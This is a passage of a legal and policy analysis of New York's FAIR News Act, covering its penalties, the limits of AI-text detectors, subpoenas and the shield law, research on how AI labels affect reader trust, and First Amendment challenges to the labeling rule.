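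The bill gives readers and journalists no right to sue. New York courts occasionally infer such a right when a statute does not mention one, but seldom when the legislature has chosen an official to enforce the statute. A reader could try suing under section 349 of the General Business Law, which covers deceptive business practices, but would have to prove both deception and injury. A journalist who found an AI article under her byline could only complain to the Attorney General, who would not be required to act.

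### How other New York laws handle penalties

Section 399-ddd of the General Business Law, which restricts how companies use people's Social Security numbers, has almost the same enforcement clause as the bill. It provides for a special proceeding on five days' notice, an injunction without proof of injury, and subpoenas. Its penalties for a single violation are also $1,000 for a first offense and $5,000 for a repeat offense.

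But section 399-ddd has three protections for companies that the FAIR News Act lacks. It sets maximum penalties, so a judge can impose less, whereas the bill sets fixed amounts. The word "may" in the bill would let a judge impose no penalty, but apparently not a reduced one, such as $300. Section 399-ddd also caps the total penalty when one act causes many violations. The cap is $100,000 the first time and $250,000 after that. And it excuses a company that made a genuine mistake despite having reasonable procedures to prevent one. Under the bill, a newspaper that had asked its freelancers about AI and received a false answer would have no such defense.

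The bill's amounts match those in New York's law on synthetic performers in advertisements, which carries fines of up to $5,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hochul, Trump Poised for Clash on AI Regulation* (2025). Penalties are far higher under the RAISE Act, which lets the Attorney General sue large AI developers that fail to make required reports or make false statements. The penalty for a first violation is $1 million, according to the New York Law Journal (2025), which calls that amount "modest".

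### What 200 unlabeled articles would cost

The bill does not define "offense", and the penalty for breaking the rule depends heavily on what the word means. For example, a newspaper might publish 200 unlabeled AI-written articles, none of them exempt, and the Attorney General might bring a single case about all of them.

| How a judge counts offenses | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole run is one offense | 1 × $1,000 | $1,000 |
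| Each article is an offense, but the higher amount applies only after a court has found an earlier one | 200 × $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Each article is an offense, and the higher amount applies from the second article | $1,000 + (199 × $5,000) | $996,000 |

The labeling rule supports counting each article, because it applies to "any news media content" and requires the label on the content itself. The newspaper could reply that courts usually interpret unclear penalty provisions narrowly, and that a "subsequent" offense should mean one committed after a warning. The middle reading seems the fairest, but the text doesn't clearly favor it.

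A $1,000 penalty would be trivial for a national chain, and possibly less than the cost of reviewing 200 articles, but a $996,000 penalty could close a small weekly. The Attorney General could threaten the highest figure in settlement talks, and a small publisher might well agree to label everything to avoid the risk. If most cases settled that way, courts could take years to decide how to count offenses.

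### Proving that AI wrote an article

The Attorney General would have to prove that generative AI substantially created the article. It is unsettled whether the state would also have to prove that the article was ineligible for copyright. Proving either would depend on what people and software each contributed, which is seldom clear from the finished page.

The best evidence would be the newsroom's own records. Most publishing software keeps a history of each article's revisions, and chatbot accounts can keep users' instructions and the answers. If these records showed that an editor had pasted in a police press release, asked for 400 words and published the answer unchanged, the case would be simple. Some AI image generators attach a record of the file's origin or add an invisible watermark, although a screenshot removes the attached record.

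The bill does not require newsrooms to keep any of these records. A publisher could set its chatbot accounts to delete conversations after a month, and it would have a duty to preserve them only if it expected a lawsuit. Small newsrooms may have no useful records, particularly if reporters use personal accounts.

Newsroom staff could fill some of the gaps by telling the Attorney General about unlabeled AI stories. They would have some protection, because New York's Labor Law prohibits employers from retaliating against workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. But employees can report only what they know about. The original bill would have required employers to tell staff when and how they used generative AI, which would have made almost everyone in a newsroom a potential witness. The sponsors deleted that requirement, which made the labeling rule harder to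 enforce.

#### What detectors can prove

If there were no records or witnesses, the Attorney General could turn to AI-text detectors, whose accuracy varies a great deal. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four detectors and found that the commercial products did much better than an open-source one. On medium and long passages, Pangram, the detector used in the newspaper audit, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. Short texts were harder to classify, which matters because weather bulletins and summary boxes are short.

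A detector's error rate can also be much higher for particular writers than its average. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) reports that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of the essays that people had written for an English-language exam. Those detectors are now out of date, but a publisher whose reporters write in a second language could fairly ask for a test on similar writing before a judge relied on a detector.

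Detectors have the most trouble with edited text. Saha and Feizi (2025) found in *Almost AI, Almost Human* that detectors often flagged human writing as AI-generated after a chatbot had only lightly polished it. A newer approach estimates how much AI has changed a text. Thai and colleagues (2025) trained a model called *EditLens* to sort texts into human-written, AI-generated and mixed. It scored 90.4 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms, and 94.7 when it only had to choose between two categories. These are good results for research, but the errors are most likely to involve mixed articles, which are also the ones where publishers and the Attorney General would disagree about the word "substantially".

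Even an accurate detector can produce many false accusations if few of the articles it checks are AI-written, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. Suppose an investigator checks 10,000 articles and AI wrote 900 of them, close to the share the newspaper audit flagged. A detector that catches 95% of AI-written articles would find 855. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the 9,100 human-written articles, it would add 91 false alarms, so about one flag in ten would be wrong.

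The table repeats the calculation for a newspaper where AI wrote only 100 of the 10,000 articles, and for a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of human writing. All the figures are illustrative, but 0.1% is about the rate at which Pangram flagged opinion pieces published before ChatGPT's release.

| AI-written articles out of 10,000 | Human-written articles wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are wrong |
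|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1% | 855 | 91 | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 900 | 0.1% | 855 | 9 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 9% |

With the less accurate detector, a flag at the newspaper that rarely uses AI is no more likely to be right than wrong. In civil cases the state usually has to prove only that its claim is more likely true than not, and flags in the other three rows would seem to meet that standard. But a flag would show only that the text was probably AI-written, not whether a reporter had chosen the facts or an editor had contributed enough original wording to qualify for the copyright exemption.

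New York courts also exclude novel scientific evidence unless experts in the field generally accept the method, so a publisher could challenge a detector's method before the judge considered its result. The Attorney General would do better to use detectors to choose which articles to investigate, and then prove the case with records and testimony, which would mean subpoenaing newsrooms.

### The objection to investigating newsrooms

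Diane Kennedy, president of the New York News Publishers Association, says that the bill would let the Attorney General "investigate how news stories are gathered and reported", as Calvert notes. The broadcasters' association overstates the power when it claims that the bill gives the Attorney General authority "to examine every newsroom", because a judge could cancel a subpoena that had no factual basis. But an AI detector's flag on a story might be enough of a basis, and almost any large newsroom will eventually have a story flagged.

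The copyright exemption makes this problem worse. If the bill covered everything AI had written, the Attorney General might need only a log of where the text came from. But to decide whether an article is exempt, investigators would also need to know what the reporter added, and the most direct way to find out is to compare the reporter's notes and drafts with the published story.

Critics also worry about selective enforcement. Borrello warned in the Senate debate that the Attorney General could bring politically motivated cases. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, urged Hochul to veto the bill, saying it could discourage critical coverage of the officials who enforce it, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative. For example, the Attorney General's office could demand drafts from a newspaper that is investigating it.

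This fear has a recent precedent. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, used a consumer-protection law to demand records from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group that had published a critical report about the social network X. In 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking the demand as probable retaliation. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2025) cited the decision in a Supreme Court brief about "bad faith use of investigative techniques". The case shows that an attorney general can misuse such a power and that courts can stop it, but only after the target sues.

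The brief was for *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, which has since made it easier to sue over state subpoenas. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed information about donors to a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centers. On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the chain could challenge the subpoena in federal court before a state court ordered it to comply, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges* (2026). King & Spalding's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) explains that the demand for donor information was itself a present injury to First Amendment rights. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that such demands can "chill" those rights even if only government officials will see the names, as quoted in Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate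 Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026).

A New York newspaper could use the ruling to argue that a demand for its reporters' notes would frighten off sources in the same way. The argument would be much weaker against a request for the log of an automated weather report. The Court did not decide whether the New Jersey subpoena was valid, so the ruling helps a publisher get into federal court but doesn't guarantee that it would win there.

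The press has other reasons to be nervous about subpoenas this year. *How subpoenas against journalists threaten press freedom* (2026), from the press-freedom group the Committee to Protect Journalists, reports that at least ten journalists at three national newspapers, including the New York Times, had received subpoenas by August. Federal agents delivered several of them to reporters' homes. These subpoenas did not concern AI labels, but they help explain why news organizations that might accept the label still object to investigations under the bill.

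### What the shield law protects

New York's shield law, section 79-h of the Civil Rights Law, would limit what the Attorney General could obtain. It prevents courts from holding professional journalists or their employers in contempt for refusing to disclose certain information. The protection is absolute for news that a journalist received in confidence and for the identity of a confidential source. It would normally cover a chatbot log containing a whistleblower's name, and the Attorney General could not get the name even by showing that it would be useful.

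Unpublished material that is not confidential, such as ordinary notes and drafts, has weaker protection. A court can order a journalist to produce it if the party seeking it makes a "clear and specific showing" that it is highly relevant, that it is critical or necessary to the case, and that it is not available from any other source. The Attorney General could often meet this test in a labeling case, because a draft may be the only evidence of who wrote what. The test would be harder to meet at the start of an investigation, when there might not yet be a definite claim for the draft to support.

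The shield law defines "news" as information about events or other matters of public concern, which may not cover some records of AI use. A chatbot's draft of a story about the mayor seems to qualify if a journalist prepared it. An invoice for the newsroom's ChatGPT subscription probably doesn't, and neither does a bare list of the articles that software generated. If a system turns forecasts into weather reports with no journalist involved, the law would protect little of the publisher's material. It would therefore tend to protect reported stories, many of which are exempt from the label anyway, and leave the most automated content open to investigation.

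This protection has two gaps. First, the bill covers any publication that provides news, but the shield law covers only people who work in journalism "for gain or livelihood". A retired teacher who runs a free football newsletter would have to label AI-written match reports, but might not be able to use the shield law against a subpoena. Second, journalists can lose the protection by voluntarily disclosing the information to someone the shield law does not cover. The Attorney General could argue that a reporter who pasted notes into a chatbot had disclosed them to the company that runs it. A judge might well reject that argument, since reporters also keep notes on email and cloud services. The original bill's duty to protect confidential material from AI tools could have reduced this risk, but the sponsors deleted it.

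### Whether the rule could work without investigations

Supporters of the bill can reply that a labeling rule would be close to voluntary without the power to investigate. Newsrooms can already label AI content voluntarily, and the newspaper audit found that they seldom do. The NewsGuild of New York praised the bill for requiring labels "under threat of financial penalty". In a memo published by the Writers Guild of America East, the Freelancers Union had asked lawmakers for "clear, enforceable guardrails", though the memo supported the longer version of the bill.

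This reply is partly persuasive. A publisher that hides its use of AI is unlikely to volunteer the evidence, and detectors cannot replace that evidence. Removing section 1803 would not stop the Attorney General from investigating newsrooms, either. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law already allows the Attorney General to investigate and sue businesses that repeatedly break the law, and it authorizes subpoenas in nearly the same words as section 1803. Even under the New York State Senate's A print, which had a labeling rule but no enforcement section, the Attorney General could have subpoenaed a publisher that repeatedly ignored the rule.

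Some investigation is necessary, but that does not justify every kind. The Attorney General could begin by asking a publisher for a sworn statement about which tools produced one article and who edited it, and ask for drafts only if the answer was implausible. Section 1803 does not require this restraint, and it does not prevent the Attorney General from requesting reporters' notes at the start.

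The power to investigate would also be least useful against some of the worst offenders. Fahy told the Senate that soon after she introduced the bill, a website published an obviously AI-generated story wrongly reporting that the bill had passed. The site listed no directors and gave no source. The Attorney General would first have to find out who ran it, and if the owner was anonymous and abroad, a subpoena might never reach anyone. A Buffalo newspaper with a known address, an editor and a lawyer would be much easier to investigate.

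## What AI labels do to readers' trust

Senator Fahy hopes the bill will protect the public's trust in reporting, which she says is at an all-time low. Calvert cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 57% of Americans had little confidence that journalists act in the public's best interests. Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, 61% had confidence, compared with 25% of Republicans and people who lean Republican. Calvert doubts that AI labels would change this, because much of the distrust is older than generative AI. Most experiments have found that people trust a labeled story or its publisher slightly less.

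### What people say they want

In research by Trusting News, a group that helps newsrooms build trust with their audiences, 94% of people wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. The group then ran a larger project with Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota, in which ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland put AI notices on real stories and invited readers to take a survey. *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* (2025) reports that more than 60% of respondents said news organizations should use AI only if they first set clear ethical guidelines, and 30% said they should never use it. Most respondents called disclosure "extremely important" for every use of AI except translation, for which 43% did.

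The respondents were not typical of the public. They had chosen to follow a link about AI, 92% were white, and 80% had at least a bachelor's degree. But Pew found a similar pattern in its survey of Americans in general.

Trusting News also asked these readers whether the notice made them more or less likely to trust the story they had just read, and 42% said less likely while 30% said more likely. People under 35 reacted more negatively than people over 55, but frequent users of AI reacted more favorably than others.

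Readers can want a label on AI-generated news and still trust the labeled story less. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that a large majority of participants supported labels on AI-generated news, and that 62% expected such labels to make headlines seem less accurate to them. People may want the label so that they know when to be careful. Strong demand for labels is therefore good evidence that readers value the information, but it isn't evidence that labels will raise trust.

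### Belief in the labeled story

Altay and Gilardi ran two experiments with almost 5,000 people. In the first, Americans rated 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half were true and half were false, and ChatGPT had written half of the 16. Some participants saw the words "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on the AI headlines. The label lowered those headlines' accuracy ratings by 0.21 points on a six-point scale. The drop was similar for true and false headlines, so the label did not help people tell them apart. Ratings of human-written headlines fell about as much when the researchers falsely gave those headlines the same label.

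*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has the best sample because it used 3,861 randomly selected adults in Britain, while most experiments in this field recruit volunteers from online panels. All the participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the report. That sentence lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range.

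The penalty was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation that news organizations already use generative AI. Wang and his colleagues collected their data in mid-2024, when about half the people they asked had heard little or nothing about the technology, so the penalty may well have shrunk since then. They also tested only one topic, and some readers may have been reacting to ChatGPT in particular.

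Not every experiment finds a drop in trust. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. Almost all of those given a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how accurate people found the message or how far it changed their minds. One possible reason is that readers can judge an argument for themselves but usually have to take a news report on trust.

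In an experiment described by The Debrief, a science news site, a prominent AI warning made accurate social media posts seem less credible but often made false ones seem more credible. The 433 participants rated posts about subjects such as food safety and heart health. The result may not carry over to a publisher's own label on a news story, because these warnings were on social media posts and said that the content had been "detected" as AI-generated.

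Labels tend to reduce trust in images more than in text. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on misleading AI images reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) Readers are better off doubting a fake picture, but *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which covers two experiments with 11,044 people, found that a label on an AI image also reduced belief in the accompanying political news when the news was true. The same could happen when a newspaper puts an AI illustration beside a reporter's own story. However, two experiments on political images in *It Works When It Works* found that labels told people how an image was made without changing how true they thought it was.

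AI labels usually lower readers' trust in written news by a few percent of the scale. That is not excessive for AI-written articles as a group, given how many more of them contained errors in the audit of American newspapers. But a label lowers trust in an accurate AI article as much as in a false one.

### Trust in the publisher

AI labels may lower readers' trust in a publisher without changing how they judge the article. Toff and Simon (2024), in *Or they could just not use it?*, showed 1,483 Americans one of three AI-written stories, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of world leaders or the investigation of Hunter Biden. People rated the publisher's trustworthiness 5.5 out of 10 on average when the story had an AI label and 5.9 when it did not. They did not find the labeled stories less accurate or fair.

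The loss of trust was concentrated among people who already trusted the news and knew how journalism works, the readers a newspaper most needs to keep. However, the publisher was fictional, so participants had no past experience of it to weigh against the label. The label also described a fully autonomous system, which goes further than the bill's wording.

Trusting News and Toff tested more ordinary uses of AI in an experiment with 3,995 Americans, again with a fictional publisher. Notices about transcribing interviews or analyzing documents caused small but statistically significant drops in trust. A notice that AI had written a first draft also lowered trust, but by too little to rule out chance. Trust therefore did not clearly fall further when AI did more of the work, since transcription involves no new writing. Transcription also would not need a label under the bill. Some readers may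 dislike any mention of AI.

A second experiment, with 2,008 people, used real stories from USA Today and Swiss Info. Notices about AI summaries caused no significant drop in trust, and notices about AI translation made almost no difference. The outlets' familiar names may have reassured readers, but these notices also linked to the publishers' AI policies and concerned milder uses of AI, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered.

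*The Transparency Dilemma* (Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 207 people found the source of a news item less credible when the item had an AI label, whether or not the topic was political. The label did not make them feel more manipulated. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust even among people who already suspected it.

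Supporters of the bill can cite *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), the best evidence that a label could protect trust. In the study, 1,500 people read public health messages. When a notice about the use of AI came first, they found the message less credible and remembered 17% less of it, but they trusted the institution behind it as much as before. When they learned about the AI only afterward, their trust in the institution fell substantially. But readers who were told nothing did not suspect AI. If the same is true of news, most publishers that hide their use of AI will never lose trust this way.

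None of this shows that labels affect trust in the news as a whole, which is what Fahy wants to protect. Altay and Gilardi found no change in trust in news or journalists among people who saw labeled headlines. Wang's team found no increase in general concern about misinformation. Surveys that last a few minutes cannot show what years of labels would do, but so far there is no sign of the benefit the sponsors promise or of a wider collapse in trust.

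### Reading, sharing and subscribing

AI labels usually affect readers' behavior less than their beliefs. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, labels on AI headlines lowered people's willingness to share them by 0.12 points out of six, a drop that could have been due to chance. *Labeling AI-generated media online* also found that labels reduced sharing less than belief. Morosoli and her colleagues found that people were less willing to share labeled stories only when the subject was political.

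Labels may also slightly reduce readers' interest in a topic. The British participants who saw the ChatGPT sentence were a little less interested in learning more about universal basic income, although their support for the policy did not change. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that labels reduce engagement on social media, but less when AI has only enhanced something a person made.

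Nearly all the experiments measure what people say they would do. Saying you would not share a headline is easier than canceling a subscription to your only local newspaper.

### Whether "AI-generated" means "false" to readers

An AI label is a poor substitute for a correction because readers react to it less strongly than to a "false" label. When Altay and Gilardi marked false headlines as "false", ratings fell by 9.3 percentage points, compared with 2.7 points for the AI label.

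When a label says "AI-generated" without explaining the term, readers seem to assume that no person was involved. In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi gave some participants a definition of the term. The label had no significant effect on people who learned that AI had only improved a journalist's text, or that it had written a first draft from sources a journalist provided. It lowered ratings among people who learned that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and by about as much among people who received no definition.

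The bill's statement would probably lead readers to make the same assumption. It must say that generative AI "substantially created" the content, but it need not mention a person. "Substantially" leaves room for some human work, but a reader skimming the top of a page may overlook the word.

Readers who assume that AI wrote all of a labeled article would often be right, because the copyright exemption would mean that most articles partly written by people need no label. But readers could be wrong to think that nobody had checked a labeled article, since the label would be the same whether or not someone had.

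### Whether a longer label helps

Evidence conflicts on whether longer labels, which explain what AI did and who checked it, reduce the loss of trust. In Trusting News' first experiment, some notices said only that AI was used. Others added how it was used, then that a person had reviewed the work, and then why the newsroom had used AI. Confidence in the publisher rose with each addition, but it was highest when there was no notice or when the notice said that no AI was used.

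Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, found the reverse. Participants read short news articles with no label, a one-line label or a detailed label of several sentences. The detailed label said that human editors had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Participants could also spend a token to see an article's source.

| Measure | No label | One-line label | Detailed label |
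|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the publisher (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Tokens spent per article to see the source | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Subscriptions dropped most clearly when a detailed label said that AI had written most of the text, with only 22% willing to subscribe. Yet about two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed label.

This experiment deserves less weight than the one by Trusting News because it analyzed the answers of only 34 people, most of them younger adults recruited around a research institute. Everyone also read the unlabeled articles first, so boredom or practice may have affected the later ratings. But its one-line label for heavy AI use, which said that an AI tool had helped to generate most of the article, is closer to the bill's statement than any other label in these experiments. That label did not reduce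 trust in the publisher, which is mildly encouraging for the bill's supporters.

The two results may also be compatible. Extra detail can reassure readers that a person was in charge, or it can show them that AI did more than they had imagined. Toff and Simon found that listing an article's sources helped, and that the AI label then did little harm to trust.

The bill would allow but not require publishers to add such details. A website could easily link to its sources below the label, while a radio station would need more airtime for every sentence it added.

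Readers also have to notice a label. In Trusting News' second experiment, more than 80% of people noticed labels at the bottom or side of the page, but only 44% noticed those that appeared when they moved the cursor over an icon. The bill requires a conspicuous label at the top, which would rule out labels hidden behind an icon but would not guarantee that people read them. Six of the 40 original participants in Prajod's experiment missed or skipped at least one label, although the labels were at the top and the researchers had told participants to read them.

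### Whether unlabeled stories gain credibility

When only some AI content is labeled, people may assume that the rest is human-made or true. In research on warnings about false claims, this is called the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier work on such warnings and notes that the effect persists even after people hear how the labeling policy works.

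Evidence for a similar effect with AI labels comes mainly from images. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI-made or AI-altered images. In the groups that saw labels, only three of the six AI images were labeled. The labels reduced people's belief that the events in the labeled images had happened by about 0.27 standard deviations, and increased belief in unlabeled posts by 0.057. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labeling made unlabeled content seem more authentic.

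Some of that extra credibility is deserved. In the German experiment, the gain was clear for genuine photographs but not for unlabeled AI images, although the sample was too small to be sure the two differed. For text, Altay and Gilardi found no significant gain for unlabeled headlines, even when only half the AI headlines had labels.

The bill could cause this effect because its copyright exemption would leave much AI-assisted news unlabeled. Readers who knew that New York required AI labels could reasonably, but sometimes wrongly, conclude that a person had written most of an unlabeled article. They might be more likely to draw that conclusion than participants in the experiments, who were not told that the law required labels. Anonymous websites that ignored the requirement would benefit too. The effect would probably be small for any one article, but unlabeled articles would far outnumber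 labeled ones.

### Whether labels inform or mislead

Opponents can argue that a label misleads people if it makes them doubt an accurate story. Wang and his colleagues warn that mandatory labels could undermine trust in correct information, and Altay and Gilardi recommend labeling harmful AI content as false instead of only as AI-generated. Opponents can also argue that labels put honest newspapers at a disadvantage, because a newspaper that admits to using AI loses some trust while a competitor that hides it loses none.

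Supporters reply that readers are entitled to know how their news was made and to decide for themselves whether to trust it less, even if publishers dislike the result. Trusting News takes this view about voluntary labels. It advises journalists to disclose their use of AI despite its own findings, because openness is part of journalism's ethics and people do not want to be tricked.

When labels are voluntary, only publishers that are open about using AI risk losing readers' trust, which is partly an argument for the bill. Requiring labels would remove the advantage of hiding AI use, but only if the Attorney General could catch publishers that still hid it. Otherwise the law would add to the burden on newspapers that already try to be open.

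Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objects that the bill singles out one technology, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative. Readers might also want to know that a story closely follows a press release, or that the reporter never left the office, but stories carry no labels for either. Supporters need a reason to treat AI differently, and the higher error rate in AI-written articles is a good one, though it is stronger for unchecked articles than for checked ones.

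Knowing whether anyone has checked an AI article settles much of the disagreement. If nobody has, readers who trust it less are responding sensibly, and the label has worked. If an editor has verified every fact, the same label will probably make readers more suspicious than they should be. The bill treats both kinds of article alike, so each side is right about some of the content the bill covers. The sponsors would have a stronger case if they defended the label as information that readers want instead of promising that it would protect trust.

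### What a field test could settle

A test on a real news site would show much more than another survey. Advance Publications, for example, could show the bill's label on its AI-written weather reports to a random half of its readers for six months. It could then compare how often the two groups returned, whether they renewed their subscriptions, and how much they trusted the site's other articles. If an editor had checked the reports, a third group could see a label that also mentioned the check.

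If many readers who saw the label left even when the reports were accurate, the opponents' fears would be justified. If readers stayed but became quicker to notice and report mistakes, the label would be helping them. If they came to trust the site's unlabeled AI articles more, that would show that the copyright exemption was giving them a false impression.

Some of this evidence may come first from Europe, where a labeling rule for AI-written text has applied since August 2026. Researchers could compare readers' behavior before and after that date, although many publishers will have avoided the label by having an editor review the text. If the New York bill became law, some publishers might show the label only to visitors from New York. Researchers could then compare those visitors with readers of the same articles in New Jersey or Connecticut.

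## Whether the First Amendment allows the rule

The First Amendment bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press", and it applies to New York as well as to Congress. Critics of the FAIR News Act argue that the label is compelled speech because it would make publishers print or broadcast something they might prefer to leave out. They say New York could not rely on the lenient test for disclosures about products, because news is not advertising. In their view, a court would therefore apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test to pass, and the bill would fail.

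Calvert writes that strict scrutiny would apply to the labeling clause. Purnell (2026) had reached a similar view in March, in *New York's FAIR News Act Would Set the Already Struggling Journalism Industry Back*. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that lawmakers were wrong to treat editorial disclosures like business disclosures. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) objects that the bill invites courts and the Attorney General to police how news organizations use a new technology.

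The choice of test matters because the state usually loses under strict scrutiny and often wins under the most lenient one.

| Test | Speech it applies to | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Noncommercial speech, when a rule restricts or compels particular content | A compelling interest, and a rule narrowly tailored to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest, a rule that directly advances it, and a reasonable fit between them |
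| *Zauderer* review | Compelled statements of uncontroversial fact about the speaker's own goods or services | A reasonable relation to the state's interest, and no undue burden |

These descriptions follow *Volokh v. James* (2025), a case about a disclosure law for social media. It was decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings federal trial judges in New York must follow. New York's lawyers appear to have conceded in that case that they would have "a very difficult time" passing strict scrutiny.

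### The label as compelled speech

The critics' leading case on newspapers is *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). The Herald had published editorials against Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the Florida legislature. A state law required newspapers that attacked a candidate to print the candidate's reply for free and as prominently as the attack. The Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down. It reasoned that replies would cost newspapers money and take up space, so editors might avoid criticizing candidates. The Court added that the law would be invalid even if replies cost nothing, because it interfered with editors' decisions about what to print.

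A label intrudes on a newspaper much less than the reply at issue in *Tornillo*. It takes one sentence, gives no space to an opponent, and does not depend on whether an article criticizes anyone. Justice William Brennan also wrote separately in the case that the Court had not ruled on laws requiring newspapers to retract defamatory statements. *Tornillo* therefore establishes that newspapers have a right to resist compelled content, but it does not settle whether that right covers a short factual statement about how a newspaper made its own article.

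*Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) is more useful to the critics on that point. North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past donations had gone to charity. The state argued that it was compelling only facts, but the Supreme Court held that compelled facts can burden speech as much as compelled opinions. A fundraiser who had to begin with a low percentage might lose the listener before making the case for the charity. The Court suggested that the state could publish the figures itself.

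However, a footnote in *Riley* helps New York. In it, the Court said that a state could still require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. Like the AI label, that disclosure briefly states a fact about the source of a message. But it accompanies a request for money, which most news stories don't contain.

The Supreme Court came closer to the question of authorship in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Ohio had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. The Court held that freedom of speech includes the choice to publish anonymously, and that readers' interest in extra information did not justify forcing McIntyre to disclose her name. Critics of the bill can argue that the choice not to disclose a chatbot's role is protected too. The comparison is imperfect, because the Court was partly concerned about retaliation against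 unpopular writers. A chatbot does not face retaliation, and a newspaper that uses one still publishes under its own name.

#### Speech that no person wrote

Because of the copyright exemption, the label would mainly apply to content that machines made almost entirely. New York could make the more unusual argument that such content contains little human speech for the First Amendment to protect.

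*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) makes that argument difficult. Florida and Texas had limited how large social media platforms could remove or rank users' posts. The Supreme Court's majority said that choosing and arranging other people's speech is itself expression. An editor who picks ten AI-written stories for a front page is making similar choices, even if the editor wrote none of the text. But the Court sent both cases back without striking down either law, because the lower courts had not examined all the ways the laws might apply.

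New York could cite Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion. She asked whether a platform's decisions would have the same protection if its owners left them to an AI tool, since the connection to any person's views would be weaker. The same question applies to a website that publishes automated stories no editor has seen.

In *RealPage v. James*, decided on 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni of the federal court in Manhattan blocked part of a New York law that stopped landlords from relying on certain software to set rents. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test for Personalized Pricing Laws* (Devlin, 2026) reports that she held the software's recommendations to be commercial speech even though no person had written them, and that she called her decision a "close call". The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that New York would struggle to persuade a court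 that AI-written news is not speech.

### Whether a news label is like a product label

New York has its best chance of defending the rule under the lenient test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device. The advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but did not mention that they might owe court costs. Ohio reprimanded him for the omission. The Supreme Court upheld Ohio's disclosure requirement because advertisers have only a minimal interest in withholding facts about their own services.

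The Second Circuit has since applied *Zauderer* to calorie counts on restaurant menus, warnings about mercury in light bulbs, and notices of employees' rights in staff handbooks. The court did not require any of these disclosures to correct a lie. New York could argue that the AI label also gives consumers a fact that helps them choose a product.

In *DoorDash, Inc. v. City of New York*, decided on 5 August 2026, the Second Circuit refused to apply *Zauderer* to a city requirement that delivery apps give restaurants the names and contact details of customers who ordered from them. The court's reason was that the information was about the apps' customers rather than the apps' own services. The AI label avoids this problem because it would describe the publisher's own article.

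It is harder to say whether the label concerns commercial speech. Rottman rightly calls that category "relatively narrow". The Supreme Court usually defines commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a transaction. A newspaper's report on the city budget does not become commercial speech just because readers pay for it or advertisers pay to appear beside it. If it did, the state could regulate almost all professional journalism under the weaker standard.

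New York would have to argue that the label is a separate statement about a product, not part of the news report. It has one precedent to work with, *CompassCare v. Hochul* (2025), a case about the staff handbooks of religious employers. The Second Circuit accepted that the employers' mission statements had full protection, but it upheld a required notice of employees' rights because the notice could appear among routine provisions about pay and leave. The FAIR News Act's label could not be set apart from the news in this way, because it would have to appear at the top of a page or open a broadcast, where it would affect how people understood everything that followed.

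#### What New York's social media case adds

The ruling in *Volokh v. James* gives New York its strongest argument that *Zauderer* can apply to companies whose business is speech. The case concerns a New York law that requires social media networks to publish a policy on how they respond to reports of "hateful conduct". The state passed it after a gunman murdered ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022. FIRE represented the challengers, and the Reporters Committee filed a brief supporting them.

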